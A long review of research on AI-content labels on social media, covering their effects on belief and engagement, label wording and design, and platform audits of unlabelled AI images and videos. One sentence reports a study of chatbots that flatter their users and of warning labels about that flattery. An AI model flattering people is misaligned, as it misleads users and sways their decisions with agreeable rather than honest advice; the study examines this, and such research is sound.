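In the later survey, about 48% of respondents thought leaving AI images unlabelled was as bad as wrongly labelling human images, 34% thought it was worse, and 17% thought it was less bad. Most expected users to lose trust in a labelling system if they noticed even rare errors of either kind.

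But participants were poor at noticing errors. Among people who saw only correct labels, 67% thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled, and 49% thought that the platform had wrongly labelled some human-made images. Among people for whom a third of the markings were wrong, the figures were 72% and 53%. People would therefore rate a nearly perfect system and a very unreliable one almost the same, at least over 24 posts. The researchers admit that the questions may have prompted people to suspect errors. Even so, a platform can't count on users noticing when it improves its detection.

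Participants also kept relying on labels that they said they doubted. In the group with wrong labels, people were more likely to believe claims, true or false, when the AI image had no label. Someone spreading false claims could therefore make them more believable by removing the label from an AI image. Wrong labels on human-made images also seemed to lower belief, but the effect was too small to be reliable, perhaps because each person saw only four such posts. The number of labelling errors made no measurable difference to how well people told true claims from false ones overall. This is expected from the design, because anyone who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would get half the posts right in either group.

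Of the participants who saw labels in the survey, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. So people want labels and follow them even though they doubt them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that a label means content was made with AI, not that it is false. They also suggest certifying authentic material, as YouTube does when it adds "Captured with a camera" to the description of a video whose metadata confirms it.

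### Which findings apply to art

Much of the evidence on belief doesn't apply to art. The watercolour dragon mentioned earlier makes no claim to believe or doubt, so a lower accuracy rating would mean nothing. The findings do apply to pictures that people value partly as records, such as wildlife photographs, portraits of real people and travel pictures. A label on one of these raises the question of whether the camera recorded the scene, as it would on a news photograph.

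The persuasion results apply even less to art, except political art. People in the American experiment could weigh an argument without knowing its author, but viewers often can't judge a painting's skill or sincerity without some belief about who made it. In the experiments on pictures, the AI label lowered judgments of these qualities most.

Some art, though, comes with a factual claim about how it was made. A seller may describe a landscape as hand-painted, or an illustrator may post a portrait as their own drawing. In these cases, an accurate AI label is direct evidence about whether the claim is true.

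The results on makers transfer best. Schilke and Reimann included artistic tasks and graphic designers, and the loss of authenticity they describe resembles what Messer found with painters. Messer's painter seemed more authentic when he explained that he had trained the AI on his own pictures and why, whereas softer wording did not remove the penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. These findings are compatible, since everyone in Messer's experiment knew that the painter used AI. A good explanation may recover part of the lost trust but not bring it up to the level of an artist who never used AI. Li and Lu's result for news images suggests the same, because people responded better to the privacy explanation but still trusted a real photograph more.

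Wrong labels could hurt artists more than most other people who post. Some participants in the discussion groups worried that platforms would falsely accuse artists of not making their own work. They also thought a wrongly labelled news photograph was fairly easy to correct, since other pictures of the same event usually exist. An illustrator has no such independent record and would have to rely on sketches, layered files or a recording of the work in progress.

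## Do people like and share labelled posts less?

People like, comment on and share posts somewhat less when the posts disclose AI use. On TikTok the drop is small, about 7 or 8%, but likes and shares affect how many people see a creator's next post and, on many platforms, how much the creator earns. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that such a drop could discourage creators from disclosing AI use.

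### A million TikTok posts

Carney, Riveros and Tully analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 TikTok accounts to see what happened after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Posts with a disclosure received 7–8% fewer likes, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, and about 7% less engagement on a combined measure. The study first appeared as a working paper, *Made with AI*, in 2024, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* published it in 2026.

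Comparing AI posts before and after the rule would not be enough to blame the disclosure, because likes rise and fall for many other reasons, such as holidays or growth in the number of users. Researchers therefore also follow a control group that the rule doesn't affect, and subtract its change:

effect of the rule = (AI posts after − AI posts before) − (other posts after − other posts before)

Suppose AI posts averaged 1,000 likes before the rule and 1,020 after it, while other posts rose from 1,000 to 1,100. If AI posts had kept pace, they would also have averaged 1,100. The rule therefore reduced their average by 80 likes, or about 7%.

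This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. On TikTok, they might not have. Viewers could have tired of AI pictures around the time the rule came in. Some creators may have stopped using AI, or hidden it, so the AI posts from before and after the rule may come from different people. A post can also lose likes because TikTok's software recommends it to fewer people. And TikTok changed its labelling more than once. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 the company said it would also label AI content made elsewhere and uploaded. An analysis that spans both changes can't easily separate their effects.

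The estimate may also be out of date, since the working paper appeared in December 2024. More recently, the company Kapwing found that low-effort AI videos made up more than half of the posts TikTok recommended to new accounts (Tubefilter, 2026). Labels could matter less to people who have become used to AI content, or more to those who are tired of it.

### Effort and the bond with a creator

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems. Carney and colleagues ran eight, all preregistered (they filed their plans before collecting the data), and found that disclosure reduced engagement in these experiments too.

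Their explanation is that viewers who learn a creator used AI assume the creator worked less hard on the post. These viewers then feel a weaker parasocial connection to the creator, which makes them less inclined to like or share. Science Says reports that perceived effort fell by 15.6% and connection by 14.5%. Lower perceived effort accounts for only part of the weaker connection.

Carney and colleagues rule out concerns about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI as other explanations for the drop. The last of these is a little surprising, since attitudes to AI did predict the penalty in the experiments on paintings. One possible reason is that a TikTok user may have watched the same creator for years, while someone rating a painting in a survey has usually never heard of the painter.

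One kind of disclosure removed the loss of connection. It mentioned Photoshop's Neural Filters, a set of AI tools in Adobe's image editor, instead of AI in general. Participants assumed that the creator had put in more effort, and the gap in parasocial connection disappeared, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*

This supports the effort explanation better than a correlation would, because the researchers changed what people believed about effort and the connection changed too. But the wording may also have changed another belief. A filter needs an existing picture, so viewers could have assumed that the creator took the photograph and AI only retouched it. To separate the two beliefs, an experiment would need a creator who spent days on a fully generated image and said so. Science Says advises creators to write something like "I spent 20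 minutes on this visual", though some followers might think 20 minutes is little effort.

If viewers are reacting to a person who seems to have stopped trying, they should mind AI labels less on accounts where everyone expects AI. Science Says notes that the results may not apply to such accounts. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, a large randomised field experiment, gives some support to this idea. It tested virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that post like people. Disclosing that a very lifelike character was virtual could evoke negative feelings. But among people who had already interacted with virtual influencers, lifelike characters with a disclosure got more engagement than less humanlike ones.

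### Emotional posts and late labels

The effect of a label also depends on the kind of post. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) ran two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people, for *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*. Participants viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were informative, like a product announcement, and others were meant to stir feelings, like a travel influencer's sunset. The table shows how far emotional engagement fell below the level for the human-created label. The figures come from Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' university.

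| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | about 24 percentage points lower | about 46 points lower |
| Informative | about 13 points lower | about 27 points lower |

Emotional posts lost nearly twice as much as informative ones under either label. Wessel's explanation, which is close to that of Carney and colleagues, is that people use social media to connect with other people and expect a real person behind an emotional post.

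These losses are much larger than TikTok's 7%, but they measure something else. The participants reported their reactions to an experimenter, and the comparison group read that a human had made the pictures, which probably made its answers more positive. On a real platform, many people never notice the label. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's figures, only around 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels, although many more may have read one without tapping it. If one in four people who saw a labelled TikTok post noticed the label (an invented share), an average loss of 7% would mean that those who noticed cut their engagement by 28%.

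In a test with emotional posts only, Seeger and colleagues also varied when people learned about the AI. If people saw the pictures first and learned afterwards that AI had enhanced them, the loss was about 13 points smaller. For fully AI-generated pictures, the timing made no difference. Wessel thinks people may feel deceived when they learn late that a machine made the whole picture, whereas an enhanced picture still has a clear human contribution. The 13-point difference was in how people felt about the posts, so it may not carry over to likes and shares.

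Instagram's menu notice for AI-edited images delays disclosure in a similar way, but the AI Act doesn't let professional users delay it for deepfakes.

### What followed two other disclosure rules

In August 2023, Kickstarter, a site where people pledge money to unfinished projects, began requiring creators to explain how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI projects with all other projects before and after the rule. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average pledge per backer also fell by about a fifth (0.602 / 0.761 ≈ 0.79).

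Projects that relied more heavily on AI lost more. Wang and Liang then ran experiments with edited versions of real Kickstarter disclosures. Heavier AI use made the creator seem less competent and participants less willing to pledge. Backers have good reason to care about competence, because they pay in advance and can't be sure the creator will deliver. Liking a post is free, which probably explains much of the difference between Kickstarter and TikTok.

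Wang and Liang identified AI projects by keyword, which could also have exaggerated the loss. Before August 2023, keywords would mostly pick out creators who chose to advertise their AI use. Afterwards, they could also pick out creators who mentioned AI only because they had to. If those creators' projects were weaker or smaller, the average for AI projects would fall even if no backer read a disclosure.

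*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compared categories of video in which AI was common with categories in which it was rare on a large online video platform. After the platform introduced a disclosure rule, AI videos received fewer plays and likes. Yet AI videos with a label did better than those without one, whether the creator or the platform had applied it.

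Both findings can be true. If AI videos averaged 100 likes before the rule, and afterwards labelled ones averaged 95 and unlabelled ones 85, both groups would get fewer likes than before, but labelled videos would get more than unlabelled ones. Li, Dang and colleagues suggest that disclosing AI use openly eases viewers' distrust. This would fit Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lose more of others' trust when someone else reveals their AI use than when they disclose it themselves, provided viewers can often recognise unlabelled AI videos.

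But the labelled videos may have done better because of who made them, and the platform's software may detect AI more easily in some kinds of video than in others. Li, Dang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan to deal with such problems in later work. For now, the result is weak evidence that a label helps.

### Comments on AI paintings

Those studies cover videos and projects of every kind. For art, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *AI vs. Human Paintings?*, collected 207 TikTok slideshows of AI-generated paintings and 210 of human paintings, with about 82,000 comments. They found the AI posts through hashtags such as "stable diffusion", the name of an image generator, which means many viewers could have known the paintings were AI-generated without an official label.

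People engaged more with the human paintings. The researchers had a computer model score every picture for aesthetic quality to check whether the AI paintings were just uglier, but the scores made no significant difference to engagement. Comments on the AI paintings were also more negative. The researchers identified seven reasons, including disappointed expectations, the pictures' hyperrealistic look and the belief that AI steals from artists.

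The AI paintings did, however, receive more comments, about 204 per post compared with 189 for the human paintings. Insults count as engagement just as praise does, so a measure that adds comments to likes can hide some of the hostility to AI work. This comparison also cannot separate the effect of knowing a painting's origin from the effect of the pictures or the accounts that posted them.

### More videos, less interest in each

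Creators who use AI can make up for weaker viewer interest by posting more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied one channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for the video company Kuaishou. About 35% of active creators on the channel had adopted the platform's own AI tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of its content. The researchers identified these videos by metadata that the tool adds, so they measured how people respond to AI videos whether or not viewers know the videos are AI-generated.

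The study matched 2,497 creators who had just started using the tool with creators who hadn't, based on followers, past views, city, subject and other factors. Over the next two months, the AI creators typically posted four more videos than their counterparts and received about as many views in total.

The researchers also compared 47,288 matched pairs of viewings and found that individual viewers were less interested in AI videos. The share of viewings that lasted at least seven seconds, or to the end of a shorter clip, was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos than for human ones, and the share that lasted to the end was 2.7 points lower. The gap in finished videos probably understates the preference for human work, because AI videos averaged 21 seconds and human ones 41, and shorter videos are easier to finish.

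The platform's recommendation software also typically showed each AI video 59 fewer times over the first month. Posting more videos can make up for these differences. In an invented example, a creator who posts 10 videos, each shown 400 times with 40% of showings becoming proper views, gets 1,600 views. An AI creator who posts 14 videos, each shown 341 times with 32.4% becoming proper views, gets about 1,550. This strategy has a limit, because the software showed new AI videos less as AI uploads grew.

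Viewers' preference for human videos may not extend to writing. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors and compares each post with others by the same author. Posts with higher AI-detection scores received more reactions and comments. They were also longer and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow, which may explain the difference.

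### Why surveys often find no change

Several survey experiments, including *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), which had 911 participants, have found that an AI label makes little difference to how likely people say they are to like or share a post. In an experiment with 479 people in China, described in The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI*, participants were more willing to engage with a product video when a headline said AI had made it.

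A loss as small as TikTok's is very hard to detect in a survey. If 10% of people like a post without a label and 9.25% like it with one, researchers who show each participant one post would need about 24,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Labeling Synthetic Content* divided 911 people among ten label designs and a control group, or about 83 in each. Showing each participant several posts helps, but not enough to make up for such small groups. A survey that finds no significant change is therefore compatible with a 7% drop on TikTok.

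Surveys also ask about a decision that people normally make without thinking. People asked how likely they are to share a post may report what they consider sensible, particularly if they know that researchers are studying them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) recommends experiments on live platforms partly because users there often don't know they are in a study, so they have no reason to adjust their behaviour.

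The effect of a label may also depend on what the posts are about. Experiments on label design mostly concern deceptive content such as deepfakes, often from sources that participants have no bond with. If a label works by weakening a bond with a creator, it would have little effect in those cases. Carney and colleagues and Seeger and colleagues, who did find a drop, studied creators' posts and profiles.

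On a platform, a small change in interest can also grow. Shi and colleagues found that, after allowing for the number of AI uploads, a rise of 0.1 in viewers' interest in AI videos relative to human ones went with a rise of about 0.27 in how often the software showed them, also relative to human ones. If a label puts off a few early viewers, the software may show the post to fewer people, so fewer have the chance to like it. This could happen on YouTube even though it promises that a label won't by itself limit a video's audience, because software that doesn't use the label still responds to what viewers do. In a survey, everyone sees the post, so researchers record only the small first reaction.

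## Does the wording or design of the label matter?

A label's wording changes what people believe about a post more than what they say they would do with it. Designers can also vary how much detail a label gives, where it appears and when viewers see it. Researchers have tested these choices mainly on misleading or news-like images, so their results apply better to a photograph of a riot than to a fantasy painting.

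### Describing the process or warning of harm

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process-based and harm-based labels in two survey experiments, with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and 4,356 that December. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had a small banner below the image. Participants reported how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claim.

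| Experiment | What the label told viewers | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| October | Made with AI | −0.14 |
| October | Altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| October | Reviewed by independent fact-checkers (headed "False") | −0.23 |
| December | Made with AI | about −0.23 |
| December | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| December | Made with AI and could mislead people | −0.34 |

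(The two approximate figures are implied by the published averages.)

Every label lowered belief. In October the "manipulated" wording had about twice the effect of the plain AI notice, but in December the plain notice lowered belief as much as the "could mislead" warning. Combining the two lowered belief by less than the sum of their separate effects, although that shortfall could be due to chance. Many people probably take "made with AI" as a hint that a claim is false, so an explicit warning adds less. Participants in the December experiment also thought the AI notice was more helpful than the warning for judging whether the content was true.

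The AI notice had no reliable effect on willingness to share or like a post in either experiment. The other labels reduced both in October. One of these also described how the image was made, calling it "artificial content that has been edited or digitally altered", so the difference in effect isn't simply due to whether a label describes process or harm. The effects on sharing were smaller in December, and many were not reliable.

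A label can inform people without changing what they share, though Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* cites the sharing result as a sign that labels don't work. The article also reports that TikTok is adding educational videos about AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found the same gap between opinion and behaviour in an experiment with 2,610 people on chatbots that flatter their users. A notice saying only that the system was AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice influenced people.

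Harm-based labels are harder to apply than process-based ones. A platform can read a provenance signal automatically, but someone has to check the facts before calling an image misleading. Harm-based labels can also make the poster seem dishonest. Höltervennhoff and colleagues review earlier research in which people correctly linked "AI Generated" to AI content but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Wittenberg and colleagues did not measure what participants thought of the poster, which would matter to an artist.

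### Words, icons and position

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, the 911-person survey experiment mentioned above, Gamage and colleagues designed ten labels that differed in tone, icon, position and detail. Each participant saw eight images, four real and four made or altered with AI. Ten groups each saw a different label on all eight images, and a control group saw no labels.

All ten designs made people more likely to think that images were AI-made, even when the images were real. "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture scored highest, averaging 3.50 out of 5, and the same words above the picture with a diamond icon scored 3.46. The wording therefore seems to have mattered more than the icon or the position, though each design combined several features. Participants found "Deepfake" ambiguous, and they wanted labels that were easy to see but did not cover the picture.

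In the study by Gamage and colleagues, people most trusted a label that combined the Content Credentials icon with a detailed description of how the image was made. Its average trust score was 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.00 to 3.35 for the other labels. But it was among the less effective designs at conveying that AI was involved, and some participants complained that there was too much to read. The researchers removed people who failed a question about the label's content, which left 62 people in this group and 81 to 98 in each of the others, so this group may have included more careful readers. They also describe a red "Deepfake content" warning as the least trusted design, although five others had lower average scores.

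None of the label designs reliably changed engagement. Besides the small group sizes, one reason may be that participants had little interest in the posts to begin with. Without a label, their average willingness to like the posts was about 1.7 out of 5, which left little room for it to fall.

The European Commission offers three optional icons for its labelling rules. In its user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when it appeared with a word such as "modified", according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

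### How much detail to give

More detailed labels are more useful to viewers but don't necessarily change how they respond to the picture. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, six AI images with one of three labels. The basic label read "AI-generated". The second added a description of the image and the name of the AI model, and the fullest also warned that the image might not represent real events. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the fullest label about 0.7 points clearer than the basic one and 1.1 points more informative.

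The label's level of detail made no measurable difference to whether participants would like or share the image, how believable they found it, or how much effort they thought it had taken. The image's subject mattered more. Participants were more willing to like harmless scenes, such as mountains and animals, than pictures of protests or police, and also found them more believable. Every AI image had a label, so the experiment can't show how any of the labels changed responses compared with no label.

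Detailed labels may be riskier in news. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested articles with no disclosure, a one-line notice or a detailed one on 40 readers. About two-thirds preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of opening a longer explanation. Yet the detailed version lowered trust and subscriptions and led readers to check sources more, according to a summary by LeeYouk and Karahalios, whose own experiment appears below. The difference is probably because an account of AI's part in the reporting gives readers more to doubt than the name of an image generator gives viewers. More source-checking could also be good for readers, even if it hurts the publisher.

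In Wang and Liang's Kickstarter experiments, people were more willing to pledge money when an AI disclosure was specific and seemed sincere. Specific wording made the creator seem more competent and less likely to be misrepresenting the project's use of AI. Very enthusiastic wording had the opposite effect. Each experiment compared two versions of a disclosure, so the results don't show whether the best wording removes the penalty for disclosing AI use.

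### "Suspected AI"

A platform that relies on a classifier is often unsure whether AI made a video, and it may want to say so in the label. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested such a label on 760 people in China, who watched short videos in imitations of Bilibili and TikTok. The videos had either no notice under the title or one that read "Content generated by AI" or "Suspected AI, please verify". Participants then rated how much they wanted to avoid similar content.

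In the first experiment, avoidance averaged 3.37 out of 7 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the uncertain one. The gap between the clear label and no label was not statistically significant, but detecting a gap that size would take about 250 people per group, twice as many as the experiment had. In the more convincing second experiment, the clear label made almost no difference, while the uncertain one raised avoidance by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect.

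Gong and colleagues attribute this avoidance to discomfort, because the video looks real while the label raises a doubt that viewers can't settle. But the label also asked viewers to verify the video, and some may have just wanted to avoid that chore. An experiment with the words "Possibly made with AI" could separate the two explanations. People also avoided videos more when the label did not match how the video was made (3.96 against 3.31).

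Gong and colleagues advise platforms to label a video only when they are confident it is AI-generated. Artists whose hand-made work a classifier wrongly flags are better off with this policy than with a permanent "suspected AI" label, although it leaves more AI work unlabelled.

### "AI-assisted" and credits for parts of an image

A plain AI label can make people overestimate how much AI did. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe research by Altay and Gilardi in which readers trusted AI-labelled headlines less, even true ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. The label "AI-assisted" might correct this, and *Unlimited Editions* (2025) cites research in which viewers responded better to collaborations between people and machines than to fully automated art. The experiments described earlier had mixed results. Instagram pictures labelled "AI-enhanced" lost about half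 as much emotional engagement as those labelled "AI-generated", but readers marked down stories just as much when a person had used AI as a tool.

Creators may also use the milder term too freely. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), readers thought disclosure more necessary when a writer had let AI take the lead, whereas writers thought it less necessary. The European Commission removed a distinction between "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" from the second draft of its code of practice on labelling. It still has separate icons, according to PayTechLaw, one for content with no human-made elements or editorial control apart from prompting, and another for existing human-made content that AI has partly modified. A picture that AI generated and an artist then painted over doesn't seem to fit either description.

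A label can be more precise by crediting AI for particular parts of an image. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, built a prototype feed in which creators list the AI techniques they used and why, and can attach the original picture and outline the altered areas. Viewers can open this record, or blur the altered areas and read the creator's explanation in their place.

Fifteen creators prepared posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers examined nine such posts. Fourteen of the viewers reported that the disclosed information helped them decide how far to trust an image. One had not known that AI could change details in a real photograph. Viewers rated the credibility of three examples, which averaged 4.27 out of 5 for an image without AI, 2.33 for a partly generated one and 1.53 for a fully generated one. The images showed different things,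 which could explain some of the gap. Viewers were often comfortable with a disclosure but still did not believe the image, which is reasonable when the disclosure says the scene was fabricated.

However, the creators were inconsistent. Six outlined nearly all of a fully generated airstrike, three outlined part of it and six outlined nothing. One selected "audio cleanup" for three still images. Crediting three posts took a median of 17 minutes, and eight creators thought such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios had no group with ordinary labels, so they can't show that credits work better.

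### Labels that certify human work

A platform or artist can label human work instead of AI work. Readers prefer work labelled as human to work labelled as AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated identical texts far higher when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes another in which people preferred news articles declared to be human-written, even though the computer-written ones had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source.

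But there is much less evidence on how a "human-made" label compares with no label, which is what an artist who adds one to a post needs to know. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, described above, ratings rose when a human label appeared, but only two images were tested with that label.

The value of a human label probably depends on how much AI work the audience expects to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Attributing some of the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. A human label might likewise add more on a site full of AI content than on one where nobody suspects AI.

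Companies already advertise human work. *Dream machine* (2026), a commentary on the creative industries, compares "human-made" to the "hand-made" labels of the industrial age and cites the soap brand Dove, which has promised never to use AI to represent real bodies. It gives no sales figures to show that such promises are profitable.

A "human-made" label is easy to abuse. People interviewed by LeeYouk and Karahalios worried that creators would claim it strategically and that nobody could define it. One artist described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours, and it is unclear whether that animation would count as human-made. A camera can record a photograph's origin in its metadata, but a drawing on paper has no such record, so certifying the drawing means checking sketches or trusting the artist.

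### Before or after viewing

Most participants in *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of sighted and blind people, wanted to know about AI use before watching a video. One reason for blind viewers is that a screen reader announcing the label during the video competes with its sound. A few participants preferred to learn afterwards, so that the label would not bias them.

Bruen and Jeon (2025), in *What's Behind the Magic?*, studied audiences at a live dance performance in front of moving images. ChatGPT helped design the images for some audiences but not for others. Twelve people learned about the AI beforehand, and nine learned only after filling in a survey. Those who didn't yet know rated the images higher for artistic merit, and those who knew found them more random.

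This is very weak evidence, since the groups were tiny and the survey had 29 questions, enough for one or two differences to appear by chance. It also doesn't measure the effect of late disclosure, because the second group had finished rating before the disclosure. The Instagram experiment by Seeger and colleagues did measure that effect, and found that a late label softened the reaction to AI-enhanced pictures but not to fully generated ones.

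### Letting viewers choose less AI

Some platforms also let viewers limit AI content in advance, instead of reacting to a label on each post. In late 2025, TikTok and Pinterest introduced settings that let users reduce the AI content in their recommendations, but neither appears to have published how many people use them. Surveys measure only interest in such controls. In the Ipsos survey mentioned above, many streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. In LeeYouk and Karahalios's experiment, 12 of the 15 viewers said they would use a similar system on their own platforms, but they had been given a checklist that included trying its blurring mode, so the experiment can't show how many would switch it on unprompted.

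A control that lets viewers filter out AI content would affect creators differently from a label. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people would see an AI picture. Of these, 8,000 don't mind AI and 10% of them like the post, while 2,000 dislike AI and only 2% of them like it, for a total of 840 likes. If everyone who dislikes AI filters it out, the creator loses 20% of the views but only 40 likes, or about 5%. The remaining viewers are also the least likely to leave hostile comments. But a control can only remove posts that the platform has identified as AI-made, so it depends on the same detection and disclosure as a label.

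### A fictional illustration and a news image

A label on a fictional illustration mainly risks spoiling the picture or misrepresenting the artist's work, since viewers won't mistake the scene for a real event. An artist who drew the figures could write "Figures drawn by hand, background generated with AI" in the description. This wording is specific and doesn't accuse the artist of anything, and its placement lets viewers look at the picture first. It might not make people like the picture more, since fuller accounts of an artist's involvement have increased the credit people give the artist more reliably than their liking for the work. A platform could reasonably put its own notice in the same place and avoid words like "manipulated" and "suspected".

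A realistic image of a news event needs a label that viewers can't miss, because the harm comes from believing the image is real. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) advises designers to pair any icon with plain text and to keep the label on the image when people share or download it. A label that is barely visible or appears for only a second doesn't comply with the EU's rules.

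The label should also say whether the claim is true, because people judge truth from "AI-generated" alone. If the event is invented, the label could read "AI-generated image. This fire did not happen." If the event is real, "AI-generated illustration of a real fire" might keep viewers from rejecting a true report, though the experiments above tested warnings, not reassurances like this. Both labels require someone to check the facts.

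An illustration and a news image could come from the same generator and contain identical provenance signals. To label them differently, a platform has to ask the uploader whether the picture appears to show a real event, or have a reviewer or classifier decide.

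## Why does much AI-made content go unlabelled?

Platforms miss a large share of AI content, even when its files carry a provenance signal. Creators who expect a label to reduce engagement have a reason not to add one, and platforms' rules exempt some AI work from labelling. Researchers have measured fairly well how often platforms miss lifelike AI images and videos. They know less about creators' decisions, and very little about how often AI-made illustrations go unlabelled.

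### Deepfakes in search results

At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from new accounts, using the same 20 keywords on each. Fifteen were about subjects where deception could do harm, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake". Removing duplicates and posts from before August 2023 left 10,722 posts. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500, with 125 from each platform, for visible signs of AI. They applied the European Commission's definition of a deepfake and judged each post as a viewer with little digital experience would see it.

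The audit found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them through searches for risky subjects. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried an AI label. The audit's abstract calls these labels platform-applied, but the count includes labels that creators added, so the platforms' own detection caught at most 14. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

With only 43 cases, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The sample is too small to rank the platforms, since it contains roughly ten such deepfakes from each. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had not identified as AI-made carried a platform's AI label. The researchers also note that their keywords and new accounts may have influenced what the platforms showed them, and that they did not study posts that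 platforms remove instead of labelling.

Posts found through the AI keywords carried labels much more often. Creators who write "ai" in a caption may be more willing to tick the disclosure box, or less likely to remove the signals in a file. The platforms' software may also take the caption into account.

The 33% figure excludes digital graphics such as illustrations and infographics, which made up about a third of the generated or manipulated posts that were not deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues left these out of their labelling rates because they couldn't tell whether the maker had used AI or ordinary software, so they couldn't count the AI graphics that went unlabelled.

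### Test uploads

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by posting AI files they made themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to generate 17 images and videos, including the ChatGPT picture of a pedestrian described earlier. In September they uploaded all 17 to each of the four platforms except YouTube, which took only the eight videos. Twenty-four hours later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The table also shows how many of the 10,722 posts in the search results carried a label.

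| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts on risky subjects with a label | Posts found by AI keywords with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 74% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 50% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 18% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 33% |

The percentages in the last two columns don't measure how reliably the platforms label AI content, because nobody knows how many of those posts were AI-made. Instagram's 19% could mean that it labels more reliably than X or that it showed the researchers more AI content.

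Missing signals explain few of the failures in the upload test. Two of the 17 files, both from the AI company Luma, had no machine-readable signal, and they account for five of the 23 unlabelled uploads. In the other 18 cases, the file contained a signal but the platform did not label it. TikTok, for example, did not label OpenAI's video or the ChatGPT picture, though both contained C2PA metadata.

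One cause is that AI tools and platforms use different standards. In March 2026, the International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains a metadata standard for photographs, reported in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Meta's AI tool marked its images using the council's standard, while OpenAI and Google used another standard, C2PA. Instagram appeared to read only the council's standard and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest checked for both but could not interpret the more complex form of C2PA that Google used. A properly marked image could therefore go unlabelled because the platform could not read its mark. The council recommends that every AI tool use both standards.

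By September Instagram was labelling files from Google and OpenAI, so it has probably started reading C2PA. YouTube labelled the Luma video, which had only a visible watermark, so its new detection system may have recognised the video from its content. But YouTube missed an OpenAI video that contained C2PA metadata, although the council had reported in March that YouTube labelled everything OpenAI's tools made. The September test included only one or two files from each tool, so a single miss is weak evidence that YouTube got worse.

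Content can also lose its label when it moves between platforms. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, only TikTok had consistently written its own label into the file, where another platform could read it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip that was properly disclosed when it was posted by a YouTube channel specialising in AI-generated explosions. Someone else then posted it on TikTok, with no disclosure, as real footage from Iran.

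### Why the audits disagree

Earlier audits used different methods and produced very different figures. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, released the first large upload test in October 2025. It posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the tool in its app. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, using more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but whether a post was labelled still depended partly on the device used to upload it.

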